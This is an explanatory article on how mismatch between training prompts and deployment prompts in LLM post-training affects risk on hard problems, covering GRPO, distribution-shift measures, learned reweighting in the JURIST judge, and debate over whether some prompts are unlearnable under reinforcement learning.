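# Mismatch between training prompts and target prompts in post-training, and how reweighting changes the risk on hard problems

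## Background: prompts, responses and the risk a model is judged on

A large language model acquires most of its general knowledge in pretraining, a long first phase in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting base model can continue a document, but that is different from answering a request. Post-training covers the later stages that turn the base model into an assistant, a coding agent or a solver of mathematics problems. Developers choose the training prompts for each stage, and the mix rarely matches that of the prompts the finished model will receive. This mismatch affects which requests the model learns to handle well and which it continues to fail on.

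### Drawing a prompt, then learning a response

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of post-training. Developers collect prompts paired with good responses, written by people or by another model, and train the model to assign a higher probability to each response. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the step that closes the gap between continuing text and following instructions.

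In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model learns from responses it writes itself, so it needs no example responses to copy. An automatic check, such as comparing the final number with a known answer or running a program against test cases, gives each response a reward, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the rewarded responses more likely.

The dominant algorithm of this kind, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each response against other responses to the same prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using GRPO to train DeepSeek's reasoning models, with 32 questions per step and 16 responses, or rollouts, per question. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each rollout's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. This division also changes how much prompts of different difficulty count. If 4 of the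 16 rollouts are correct, each correct one scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes rollouts with positive scores more probable and rollouts with negative scores less so.

Distillation trains one model, the student, using a signal from a second model, the teacher. In the classical version, the student learns to imitate responses written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses, and training moves the probabilities it assigns to them towards the teacher's.

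These methods look quite different, but Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, write all of them in one form. Call the prompt x, the response y, the model's probability of that response π(y|x) and the teacher's T(y|x). Every method draws x from a distribution D and then raises the average of some quantity:

| Method | Source of the response y | Quantity to raise |
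|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | the dataset | log π(y\|x) |
| Classical distillation | the teacher | log π(y\|x) |
| On-policy distillation | the model itself | log [T(y\|x) / π(y\|x)] |
| Reinforcement learning | the model itself | reward r(x, y) |

The rows differ only in how the model learns to respond. The draw of x from D is common to all four, and D is the *prompt marginal*: the probability distribution over prompts from which training draws, leaving aside the responses. ("Marginal" is the statistician's word for the distribution of one variable in a pair when the other is ignored.)

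Current models are post-trained in several stages, each with its own prompt marginal. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate specialist for each domain, by fine-tuning and then by GRPO on prompts from that domain, and merging more than ten of these specialists into one student by on-policy distillation. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence with twelve specialists. A mismatch can enter at any stage, including distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that kept the mathematics questions the same and changed only the instructions wrapped around them. The student improved more when these instructions matched those used in the teacher's own post-training. Matching the content of the prompts to the teacher's training also helped.

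*Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists the public mixture that Nvidia released for reinforcement learning with its Nemotron 3 Nano model: 22,056 mathematics prompts, 19,169 coding prompts, 19,670 science prompts and 16,575 prompts that test instruction-following. If training draws evenly from this pool, the prompt marginal is about 28% mathematics, 25% coding, 25% science and 21% instruction-following. The supervised data for DeepSeek-R1 was less balanced. Of its 804,745 examples, 49% were mathematics, 26% code and 22% general requests, while science and logic puzzles each made up little more than 1%. It would be unusual for mathematics to make up half of the prompts sent to a chat service. DeepSeek built the reasoning part of this set by sampling several responses to each prompt and keeping only the correct ones, so a prompt could appear more than once, and a prompt with no correct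 response was left out.

All of these proportions can be changed. *CurveRL* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an outside environment, the agent influences the situations it meets only indirectly, through its actions. With verifiable rewards, the developer picks the prompts directly and can also decide how heavily each one counts.

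### The target distribution and its risk

The *target distribution* is the distribution of prompts on which the model is meant to do well, usually those it will receive in deployment. Developers often have few examples from it. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem and aims for a low expected loss on the target distribution, using the little data available from it and abundant data from a general training distribution. For example, a company that adapts a model to a narrow professional domain has a small set of domain examples and a large general corpus to supplement them.

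The *target risk* is the model's expected loss on prompts from the target distribution. When responses can be checked automatically, the natural loss is 1 for an incorrect response and 0 for a correct one. Each prompt x has a pass rate p(x), the probability that one sampled response to it is correct, so the target risk is the average of 1 − p(x) over target prompts.

An average over millions of different prompts gives a developer little to act on, so it helps to sort them into *regions*, groups of similar prompts defined by topic, task type or difficulty. If every prompt belongs to exactly one region, the average splits into a sum:

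**target risk = Σ over regions (share of the region in the target × failure rate in the region)**

If t is a region's share of the target prompts and f is the model's failure rate in that region, the target risk is R = t₁f₁ + t₂f₂ + …, summed over all regions. This formula is exact. Replacing the target shares with the training shares gives the model's failure rate on the kind of prompts it trained on. A developer who watches only this second rate can see it fall while the target risk hardly changes.

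The failure rate f in the formula has to be the rate on *target* prompts from each region. Suppose "hard mathematics" means competition problems in the training set and research questions in deployment. A failure rate measured on the competition problems would then be the wrong value for f, even though both kinds of prompt have the same label. Regions have to be narrow enough that the training and target prompts inside them are alike.

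### When the prompts change and when the right answer changes

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the distribution of inputs between training and target, while the distribution of outputs given an input stays the same. For a language model, this means that the mix of prompts changes but a good response to each prompt stays the same. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent condition is that the same check would give the same response to a prompt the same reward in both settings.

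The other possibility is that the standard for a good response changes. Users may want two-sentence answers when the training responses were two pages long, or the reference solutions may use an outdated version of a programming library. Choosing different prompts can't fix this, because the training signal is wrong for prompts the model has already seen.

DeepSeek's first reasoning model, R1-Zero, had two problems, only one of which concerned the prompt marginal. Its reinforcement learning used only reasoning prompts, and *DeepSeek-R1* attributes its limited performance in writing and open-domain question answering to that narrow focus. DeepSeek addressed this gap in coverage in the successor, R1, by adding non-reasoning data. R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of reasoning, which its reward for correct, properly formatted answers did not discourage. To address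 this, DeepSeek added a term to R1's reward for the proportion of words in the target language, which slightly lowered performance.

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies a different problem with a similar name. In that problem, the software engine that generates rollouts and the engine that computes updates assign different probabilities to the same token, even though the parameters are identical.

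### When a wrong marginal does no harm

Covariate shift is not a problem when a model is flexible enough to give the right response to every prompt at once and has ample training data in every region. The model can then learn each region from that region's own examples. The proportions between regions stop mattering, because being right on easy prompts doesn't make it worse on hard ones.

Ge and colleagues prove a precise version of this for *well-specified* models, in which some setting of the parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs exactly. Plain training on n examples from the wrong input distribution then reaches an excess loss on the target of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n. Here I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the training and target distributions, which measure how much information a typical example from each carries about the parameters. With no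 shift, the trace equals the number of parameters. It grows when the target depends on parameters about which the training examples carry little information. The wrong input distribution therefore still reduces accuracy at any given n, but the reduction shrinks towards zero as n grows. No other method that sees only the training data can do better by more than a constant factor. In particular, weighting examples to imitate the target does not help. Shimodaira had shown in 2000 that plain training beats the weighted alternatives in the limit of unlimited data, and Ge and colleagues extended this to finite samples and to all algorithms.

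The guarantee fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters is right for every input. Plain training then finds the parameters that fit best on average under the training proportions, and weighting is better in certain worst cases. Ge and colleagues argue that today's very large models are approximately well-specified. That is plausible in terms of expressive power, but the theorem also requires the amount of data to pass a threshold, and its basic version assumes that the training loss has a single minimum, which is not true of a neural network. The theorem therefore supports ignoring the prompt marginal of a language model only by analogy.

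Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found in experiments that weighting some training examples more than others affects a deep network early in training, but that the effect fades over later passes through the data if the network can separate all its training examples. Once the network fits every example, there is no longer a trade-off between fitting one and fitting another. It may still be wrong on new prompts from a region where it had only a few training examples.

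### Why it matters in practice

The simplest reason is that examples are scarce. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Data Difficulty and the Generalization–Extrapolation Tradeoff in LLM Fine-Tuning*, studied the effect of scarcity using synthetic school-level arithmetic problems whose difficulty is the number of operations needed. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model already familiar with problems of 2 to 8 operations, fine-tuned copies of it on problems of a single difficulty (6, 10 or 14 operations), and tested each copy on problems of 2 to 20 operations. Fine-tuning on relatively easy problems improved performance on easy test problems but worsened it on harder ones. Liu and colleagues call the loss caused by the distance between training and test distributions an extrapolation gap. Fine-tuning on too few very hard problems made the model worse at every difficulty. They attribute this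 to a generalization gap, meaning that the model had not properly learned even its training distribution. Larger training sets of hard problems began to improve performance on hard test problems. The training loss had converged in all these runs, so the poor results were not due to too few passes over the examples.

That result also means the simplest remedy, moving all the training to the hard region, can fail as badly as neglecting that region if it has too few examples to learn from.

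Capacity and training steps are limited too. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes over its questions, so a typical question came up once or twice. At 32 questions a step, a region with 5% of the prompts supplies one or two of them, and the other thirty change the same shared parameters to fit other problems. Developers have responded to this competition in opposite ways. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super on all its reinforcement learning environments jointly in the main stage, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) explains that keeping the full mixture in every update helps prevent regressions on individual tasks. For V4, DeepSeek replaced its mixed reinforcement learning stage with separate specialists, and *DeepSeek-V4* presents distillation as a way to avoid the performance loss that mixed training often causes.

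Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty because it can only reinforce successes that occur. When all the rollouts for a prompt are wrong, every reward equals the group average, so every score is zero and, as Wang and colleagues note, the update is trivial. If the model solves a prompt once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 rollouts will contain no successes about 98% of the time. The prompt can therefore make up a large share of the training set and still teach the model almost nothing. Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem if someone can supply a correct response, but not if the responses are the model's own filtered successes.

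### A running example

The following example uses illustrative numbers that do not describe any actual model. It divides prompts into two regions, easy and hard, and has a training set of 10,000 prompts.

| | Easy prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target distribution | 80% | 20% |
| Share of the training set | 95% | 5% |
| Number of training prompts | 9,500 | 500 |
| Model's failure rate | 2% | 60% |

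The example is a pure case of covariate shift because only the proportions of easy and hard prompts differ between training and target. Easy prompts are alike in both, as are hard prompts, and each prompt has the same right response. Hard prompts are a minority in both, but they still account for most of the target risk because the model fails on them much more often.

The 60% is an average, so different pass rates on individual hard prompts can produce it. Every hard prompt might have a pass rate of 0.4, or the model might always solve two hard prompts in five and never solve the other three. The target risk is the same in both cases, but they are very different for reinforcement learning because GRPO gets a mixture of right and wrong rollouts to compare on nearly every hard prompt in the first case and on none in the second.

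## Defining the target and finding where the risk lies

The running example assumes a target distribution of 80% easy prompts and 20% hard ones. In practice, a developer has to estimate these proportions, and every available source leaves out some of the prompts the model will receive.

### Choosing the target

The most direct source is a log of prompts that people have already sent to a model. Researchers often use two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M, from a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models, and WildChat, from a free chat service whose users agreed to share their conversations. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) says that LMSYS users are mainly evaluating models and that their prompts include more edge cases and ill-defined tasks, while WildChat is closer to everyday needs. LMSYS also overrepresents English. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) reports that 76.3%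 of 600 sampled LMSYS conversations were in English, although English accounts for an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

People also keep some prompts out of public logs. The French government runs a model-comparison site that may publish any prompt it receives, and *compar:IA* (2026) warns that users are therefore reluctant to submit confidential or work-related queries, which leaves law and healthcare thinly covered. A company's private logs partly avoid this problem, but users may stop sending requests that the model always gets wrong, so the logs can underrepresent hard problems. Relatedly, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, expect WildChat's statistics to change considerably as models become more capable.

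A benchmark is more convenient because its prompts come with a way to check the answers, but it tends to leave out work that is hard to check. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched the tasks in 43 AI agent benchmarks to US occupations. Most tasks fell under computer and mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the examples and legal work 0.3%, although most of the work in both is digital. Benchmarks can also miss what users want within a single field. *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) found that climate benchmarks concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want knowledge they can apply.

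Programming shows the same problem in more detail. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 sessions between software engineers and a coding agent. New features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used benchmark, but under half of the engineers' messages in sessions with at least three messages. The rest included questions, planning, code review and requests to run things. The researchers also classified three public collections of coding sessions the same way and got a different mix for each. They conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone, so a developer should name the intended use and measure that. One of the three collections comes from *SWE-chat* (2026), which reports that the most common request was for help understanding existing code.

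Before a product has users, a developer may have only a stated requirement, such as a list of tasks the model must perform. OpenAI started this way with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI asked hired labelers to write prompts for the uses that customers had mentioned when applying for access. Such a list doesn't show how often each use will occur, and it omits any use that nobody thought to request.

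All three of these targets count every failure equally. A developer can instead multiply each region's share t and failure rate f by the harm c that a failure there causes, and minimise the sum of t × f × c. But c is hard to estimate. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues weight occupations by total wages as well as by employment, and the wage weighting makes the neglect of management look worse. Wages measure what employers pay for work, which can be very different from the harm a mistake causes. Weighting by wages would count low-paid care work for little, even when its errors are serious.

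### What happens when training prompts come from somewhere else

InstructGPT was also an early test of how much the source of the prompts matters. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on prompts from labelers and from customers using the company's trial interface, then applied reinforcement learning based on human preferences. For comparison, they fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two collections that turn public language-processing datasets into instructions. On prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time (both ±4 percentage points).

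These figures overstate the effect of the prompts, because only InstructGPT had gone through reinforcement learning. A fairer comparison is with OpenAI's intermediate model, which had only supervised fine-tuning. Against that model, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model 26.8%, while InstructGPT won 73.4%. So customers' prompts seem to have helped even without reinforcement learning. But the responses also differed, because OpenAI's labelers wrote their own demonstrations, whereas many public datasets call for a category or a short answer. The experiment therefore combined covariate shift with a change in what counted as a good response.

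Ouyang and colleagues explain the result mainly by the share of prompts in each region. Public datasets are weighted towards tasks that are easy to score automatically, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

A more recent experiment used real users' prompts for both training and testing. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) divided WildChat's English prompts by date, user type and location. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on one part and tested them on another. GPT-4o chose the better of two responses, one from the fine-tuned model and one from an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the tested part. Seegmiller and Preum also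 measured the similarity of the two sets of prompts with MAUVE, a score calculated by converting texts to numerical vectors and comparing them. A score near 1 means the sets are alike, and random splits of WildChat scored 0.96.

| Difference between training and test prompts | MAUVE similarity | Lost to the oracle | Beat the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Type of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
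| Location | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Models trained on older prompts did only modestly worse, losing 44% of comparisons and winning 37%. Training on the wrong type of user did far more harm, even though those prompts were slightly more similar to the target prompts by MAUVE. Text similarity was therefore a poor guide to which shift would matter more. Seegmiller and Preum noticed that heavy users often send the same template repeatedly, so an oracle trained on those users had probably seen near-copies of its test prompts. This may explain part of the gap between user types. WildChat's responses also come from several OpenAI models, so the groups may differ in their responses as well as their prompts.

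Training prompts can differ from target prompts even when their topics match. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes open training sets as written in one uniform, well-punctuated voice, without the terse lower-case typing, non-native phrasing and mixing of languages found in real messages. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) tested how such differences affect coding agents. They found that 88% of real requests contained little beyond a statement of the problem, compared with 7% of the problems in two standard benchmarks. When they rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match real requests, without changing the underlying task or its correct solution, the success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 percentage points on average. Casual wording alone had only a small effect. Missing information mattered more, and stating the desired behaviour raised success on bug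 fixes by about 8 points. Region shares would not reveal this mismatch, because both versions of a request belong to the same type of task.

### Measuring the mismatch

The simplest measure compares region shares. The developer sorts a sample of training prompts and a sample of target prompts into the same categories and compares the percentages. Slinko and colleagues had a language model sort messages into 16 types of task. Three different models agreed on 76.1% of the labels, so a small difference in shares could come from the labelling. To get a single number, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far two distributions P and Q lie from their average M:

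**JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)**

The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. In the running example, where 95% of training prompts and 80% of target prompts are easy, it is only 0.04, even though the failure rate on the target mix is nearly three times the rate on the training mix. The divergence does not account for how often the model fails in each region.

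Training and target prompts can also have the same topic shares but differ in difficulty, so a second check compares their difficulty histograms. The developer samples several responses to each prompt from the current model and counts the prompts at each pass rate, allowing for the noise in estimates from a few samples. In the running example, this would show how pass rates are distributed across the hard prompts, where the average failure rate is 60%.

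Ready-made difficulty labels are a poor substitute. *JURIST* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that judge which of several candidate programs is correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each problem in a sample of programming problems eight times. It chose correctly 55% of the time on "hard" problems from the website LeetCode and 71% of the time on those from AtCoder, almost the same as on AtCoder's "medium" problems. The histogram also has to be redone as models improve. A 1.7-billion-parameter model was always right or always wrong on 38% of easy problems, and the 8-billion-parameter model on 70%.

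The third method needs no categories. The developer mixes training and target prompts, trains a classifier on part of the mixture to tell them apart, and measures its accuracy on the rest. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) develops this into a statistical test. If the mixture is half and half and the accuracy is reliably above 50%, the two distributions differ. The classifier can also show where they differ. If it estimates a probability c that a prompt came from the target, then c/(1 − c) estimates how many times more common such prompts are in the target than in training. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) generalizes this estimate to unequal sample sizes, using a known constant to correct for the imbalance.

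In the running example, a classifier whose only input is whether a prompt is easy or hard does best by assigning easy prompts to training and hard prompts to the target. It correctly classifies 95% of the training prompts and 20% of the target prompts, for an accuracy of 57.5%. With 1,000 held-out prompts that is clearly above chance, but with 100 it could easily be luck, and target prompts are often scarce. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) lists this lack of statistical power among the method's drawbacks, along with the need to set aside part of the data, which makes it unsuitable for small samples.

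A classifier can also find differences that hardly matter. In Kim and colleagues' data, 87% of real coding requests were casual and 94% of benchmark problems were formal. A classifier could therefore tell the two apart about 90% of the time from formality alone, yet changing the style had little effect on success. None of the three measures shows how much harm a mismatch does, so the developer also needs failure rates.

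### Which region causes the failures

On the training mix, the model in the running example fails on 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60% = 4.9% of prompts. On the target mix it fails on 0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 60% = 1.6% + 12.0% = 13.6%. Hard prompts account for 12.0 of the 13.6 points, or 88% of all target failures. The two mixes also disagree about which improvement is better:

| Change to the model | Failure rate on the training mix | Failure rate on the target mix |
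|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 13.6% |
| Remove every easy failure | 3.0% | 12.0% |
| Cut hard failures from 60% to 50% | 4.4% | 11.6% |

A developer who measures progress on the training mix would choose to perfect the easy prompts, but raising accuracy on the hard prompts from 40% to 50% would improve performance on the target more.

Each point of improvement is still worth more in the easy region. Lowering the failure rate by one point there reduces the target risk by 0.8 points, compared with 0.2 in the hard region, because each region's failure rate is weighted by its share. But the easy region has only two points left to gain. Which region should get the next month of work depends on how much work it takes to gain a point in each, which the decomposition doesn't measure. It does give the most that work on a region can reduce the target risk, which is the region's share times its failure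 rate.

A developer also has to estimate these failure rates from a limited number of checked prompts. A random sample of 500 target prompts would contain about 100 hard ones, so the estimated hard failure rate would have a standard error of about 5 points, too large to detect a 10-point improvement reliably. Sampling each region separately and then weighting the results by target share works better. For a fixed number of checks, sampling each region in proportion to t√(f(1 − f)) gives the most precise estimate of the target risk. Hard prompts would then make up 47% of the checked sample instead of 20%.

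A region's importance depends on its share of the target as well as its failure rate. Suppose hard prompts were only 1% of the target, with the same failure rates. The target risk would be 1.98% from easy prompts plus 0.60% from hard prompts, or 2.58%, so easy prompts would account for 77% of it. Solving every hard prompt would reduce the risk to 1.98%, while halving the easy failures would reduce it to 1.59%. With these failure rates, hard prompts account for more than half of the failures only if they make up more than about 3.2% of the target.

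This conclusion can reverse if failures on hard prompts do more harm than failures on easy ones. When the hard region's share is 1%, it again accounts for most of the expected harm if a failure there is more than 3.3 times as harmful as an easy one. Rare but harmful behaviour needs separate treatment for the same reason, since a one-in-a-million case will occur about a thousand times in a service that handles a billion prompts.

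### JURIST: a measured case and a first remedy

The programming judge in *JURIST* shows the same pattern in a real system. When a model writes several candidate programs for a problem, the judge reads them in pairs, reasons about them and votes for the one it judges better. Its reward is verifiable because it depends on whether the chosen program passes the tests. Qin and colleagues trained the 1.7-billion-parameter judge with GRPO on problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

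The problems are split by release date to imitate deployment. The training set has problems released before August 2024, and the test set has 131 problems from February to April 2025. A smaller "meta set" covers the months in between. The later problems are harder, and stronger models wrote the candidate programs for them.

| | Training set | Meta set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems | 23.0% | 27.9% | 46.6% |
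| Hard problems from AtCoder | 9.3% | 21.3% | 34.4% |

A judge trained without weights made the wrong choice on 31.5% of hard test problems. Hard problems accounted for 86.5% of its errors, close to the 88% in the running example, although here they make up nearly half of the target.

The judge could not have avoided most of those errors. On about a quarter of the hard problems, every candidate program was wrong, so even a perfect judge would have scored only 75.4% on them. The unweighted judge made about 22 errors on the 131 problems, and about 17 of those were on problems with no correct program to choose. About 4 of the 5 or so avoidable errors were on hard problems. The hard region therefore still accounts for most of the avoidable errors, but better training of the judge could gain much less than the 86.5% suggests.

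Qin and colleagues used the meta set to decide how much each part of the training set should count. Their main version has six weights, one for each combination of two websites and three difficulty levels. Training alternates between two steps. The judge first takes a small step on the weighted training data. The algorithm then adjusts the weights in whatever direction would have made that step reduce the loss on the meta set further. For an individual example, the push on its weight is proportional to a product:

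**push on the weight ∝ learning signal × alignment**

Under GRPO, the learning signal is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the judge chooses correctly on an example. The signal is zero if the judge always gets the example right or always gets it wrong. The alignment is positive if learning from the example lowers the loss on the meta set, and negative if it raises that loss. Midway through training, the weight was rising for 62% of medium examples and 60% of hard ones, compared with 45% of easy ones.

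The learned weights raised accuracy by 1.37 points overall and by 2.62 points on hard problems. Other uses of the same data did worse than no weighting at all:

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy on hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Training set, unweighted | 83.4% | 69.0% |
| Meta set alone | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Both sets pooled | 82.8% | 67.7% |
| Training set cut down to the meta set's mix | 82.2% | 66.9% |
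| Training set with learned weights | 84.7% | 71.6% |

Cutting the training set down to the right mix left only 42.7% of the examples. Fixed weights that favoured the rarer categories scored 2.0 points lower than learned weights on hard problems, averaged over candidates from four models. Learning the weights increased training time by 20% but did not change the cost of using the judge. In one evaluation, the weighted judge matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 on hard problems at 73.8%, and cost $0.23 to run compared with $106.48 for Sonnet.

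The gain of 2.62 points on 61 hard problems is small, equivalent to solving between one and two more problems. Both gains were statistically significant over ten evaluations, but these repeated only the judge's random sampling on the same 131 problems, so they do not measure how the result would vary with other problems. It is more reassuring that learned weights also raised average accuracy on hard problems by 2 to 3 points across three other training objectives, with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

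The meta set may not need to come from close to the test period. When Qin and colleagues built it from a different benchmark, BigCodeBench, average accuracy fell from 58.0% to 57.4% overall and stayed at 38.9% on hard problems. A developer with no recent target prompts may therefore still be able to learn useful weights from related problems.

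## Estimating how hard each prompt is

Sorting prompts into easy and hard regions requires a pass rate for each prompt, which a developer can only estimate. The pass rate depends on the prompt, the model, and the sampling settings. A problem that a small model almost never solves may be routine for a larger one, and a prompt's pass rate can change as the model trains. If the maximum response length is too short, a response that is cut off before reaching its answer counts as wrong.

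### What a few rollouts can show

The direct method is to sample N rollouts, count the correct ones, K, and use K/N as the estimate. If the rollouts are independent, K follows a binomial distribution, and the estimate has

**standard error = √(p(1 − p)/N)**

For a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.10, 8 rollouts give a standard error of 0.11, which is larger than the pass rate itself. All 8 rollouts fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸). Another 19% of the time, two or more succeed, so the estimated pass rate is at least 0.25. Reducing the standard error to 0.02 would take 225 rollouts.

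| True pass rate | No success in 8 rollouts | No success in 16 | No success in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 85% | 72% | 52% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 3% |
| 40% | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Averages over a region are much more reliable. In the running example, 8 rollouts for each of the 500 hard training prompts make 4,000, enough to estimate the region's average pass rate to within about a percentage point. These rollouts would also show whether every hard prompt has a pass rate of 0.4 or the model always solves 200 of them and never solves the other 300. But if those 300 prompts had a pass rate of 2%, about 255 of them would still show no success. Their 2,400 rollouts would contain about 48 successes, so the developer would know that some of these prompts are solvable without knowing which.

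Choosing prompts by a noisy estimate also creates a bias. Of 1,000 prompts with a true pass rate of 10%, about 430 will produce no success in 8 rollouts. If a developer labels those 430 as unsolved, trains the model and samples again, their pass rate will seem to rise from 0 to 10% even if training did nothing. To measure progress on prompts chosen this way, the developer needs to sample them again before training and compare that pass rate with the one after training.

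### The claim that some prompts are unlearnable

Chen, He and Zhao (2026) argued in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* that many hard prompts do not improve under reinforcement learning even when the model sometimes solves them. They trained three small models with GRPO on mathematics problems. They called a prompt hard if the model initially solved it less than 10% of the time. They called a hard prompt unlearnable if the model produced at least one correct rollout for it during training but still solved it less than 10% of the time after training, estimated from 32 rollouts. To reduce noise, they trained each model three times and kept only the prompts that were unlearnable in all three runs or learnable in all three.

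| Label | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable | 25.6% | 14.2% | 31.6% |
| Unlearnable | 30.2% | 16.7% | 21.9% |
| No reward in at least one run | 23.5% | 47.2% | 37.7% |

These are shares of the hard prompts. The remaining 9% to 22% presumably changed label from one run to another.

If the claim is right, giving such prompts more weight would achieve little. Chen and colleagues tried several ways to help the model learn them, but none closed the gap with learnable prompts. They kept one in eight rollouts correct for every prompt, replaying old successes where necessary. They also relaxed the limits that GRPO places on each update, trained on the unlearnable prompts alone with groups of 64 rollouts, and fine-tuned the model on correct responses from a larger model.

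They then compared gradients, the directions in which each prompt's correct rollouts push the model's parameters. Gradients from unlearnable prompts were less similar to those from the rest of the training set, so learning from other prompts would help less with the unlearnable ones. GPT-5-mini also rated the reasoning in the unlearnable prompts' correct rollouts as worse. Chen and colleagues concluded that the model represents these problems in a flawed way that reinforcement learning cannot easily repair. They acknowledged that their threshold was a practical choice and that some prompts would lie close to it.

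### What survives a more careful measurement

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined the claim using Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1,023 MATH prompts and five training runs with different random seeds. They found that the model did improve on the prompts Chen and colleagues had labelled unlearnable, at about a third of the rate for learnable ones. Training reward on the unlearnable prompts rose by an average of 0.033 per 100 steps, compared with 0.110 on the learnable prompts. Separate tests before and after training, with 256 rollouts per prompt, showed a larger gain on the unlearnable prompts, whose average pass rate rose by 12 to 13 percentage points in every run. It therefore ended above the 10% threshold that had defined the group. Selection bias cannot explain this gain, because both tests used fresh rollouts.

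The set of unlearnable prompts also depended heavily on how the runs were combined. Chakma and colleagues started with 292 prompts that the same reference model had solved in at most 10% of 128 rollouts. The original rule removed every prompt that had earned no reward in at least one of the five runs, which left 74. Removing only the prompts that had earned no reward in any of the five runs left 228. Using just one run left between 145 and 150, depending on the run.

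The original rule removed 218 prompts, but the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 rollouts. A prompt that earns no reward during training may have had too few attempts.

Requiring a prompt to measure as hard in every run changes which prompts qualify, even if the aim is to reduce noise. A prompt with a true pass rate of 8% should count as hard under a 10% threshold. Its measured pass rate falls below that threshold about 75% of the time in a single run of 32 rollouts, but only about 24% of the time in all of five such runs. Adding runs leaves only prompts with pass rates close to zero, and the requirement that each prompt earn a reward in every run removes those too, so with enough runs the set would be empty.

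Sampling noise alone could produce about 81% of the disagreement between training runs. Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two sets of prompts as the number of prompts in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 rollouts per prompt, sets from different training runs had an agreement of 0.75, while sets from two measurements of the same model had an agreement of only 0.80.

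They then estimated the distribution of true pass rates and used it to predict how agreement depends on the number of rollouts:

| Rollouts per prompt | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 | – |
| 16 | 0.73 | – |
| 40 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 242 | 0.90 | – |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | – |

The predictions for 40 and 64 rollouts are the best test of the method, because Chakma and colleagues fixed them before collecting the data. The last two rows are projections beyond the range they measured. All the figures depend on how many prompts lie near the threshold, so another model or dataset would need its own calculation. More rollouts can slightly reduce agreement, because successes come in whole numbers. Under a 10% threshold, a hard prompt can have at most one success in 10 rollouts, but also at most one in 19, which makes the effective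 threshold 5.3%.

The gradient evidence also weakened. Hard prompts have fewer correct rollouts to average, so their gradients are noisier, and noise makes gradients look less alike. In the original comparison, gradients from easy prompts were 2.3 times as similar to one another as gradients from unlearnable prompts. With 11 correct rollouts for every prompt, the ratio fell to 1.5. Only 28 of the 71 unlearnable prompts had enough correct rollouts for this comparison, and those were the easier ones.

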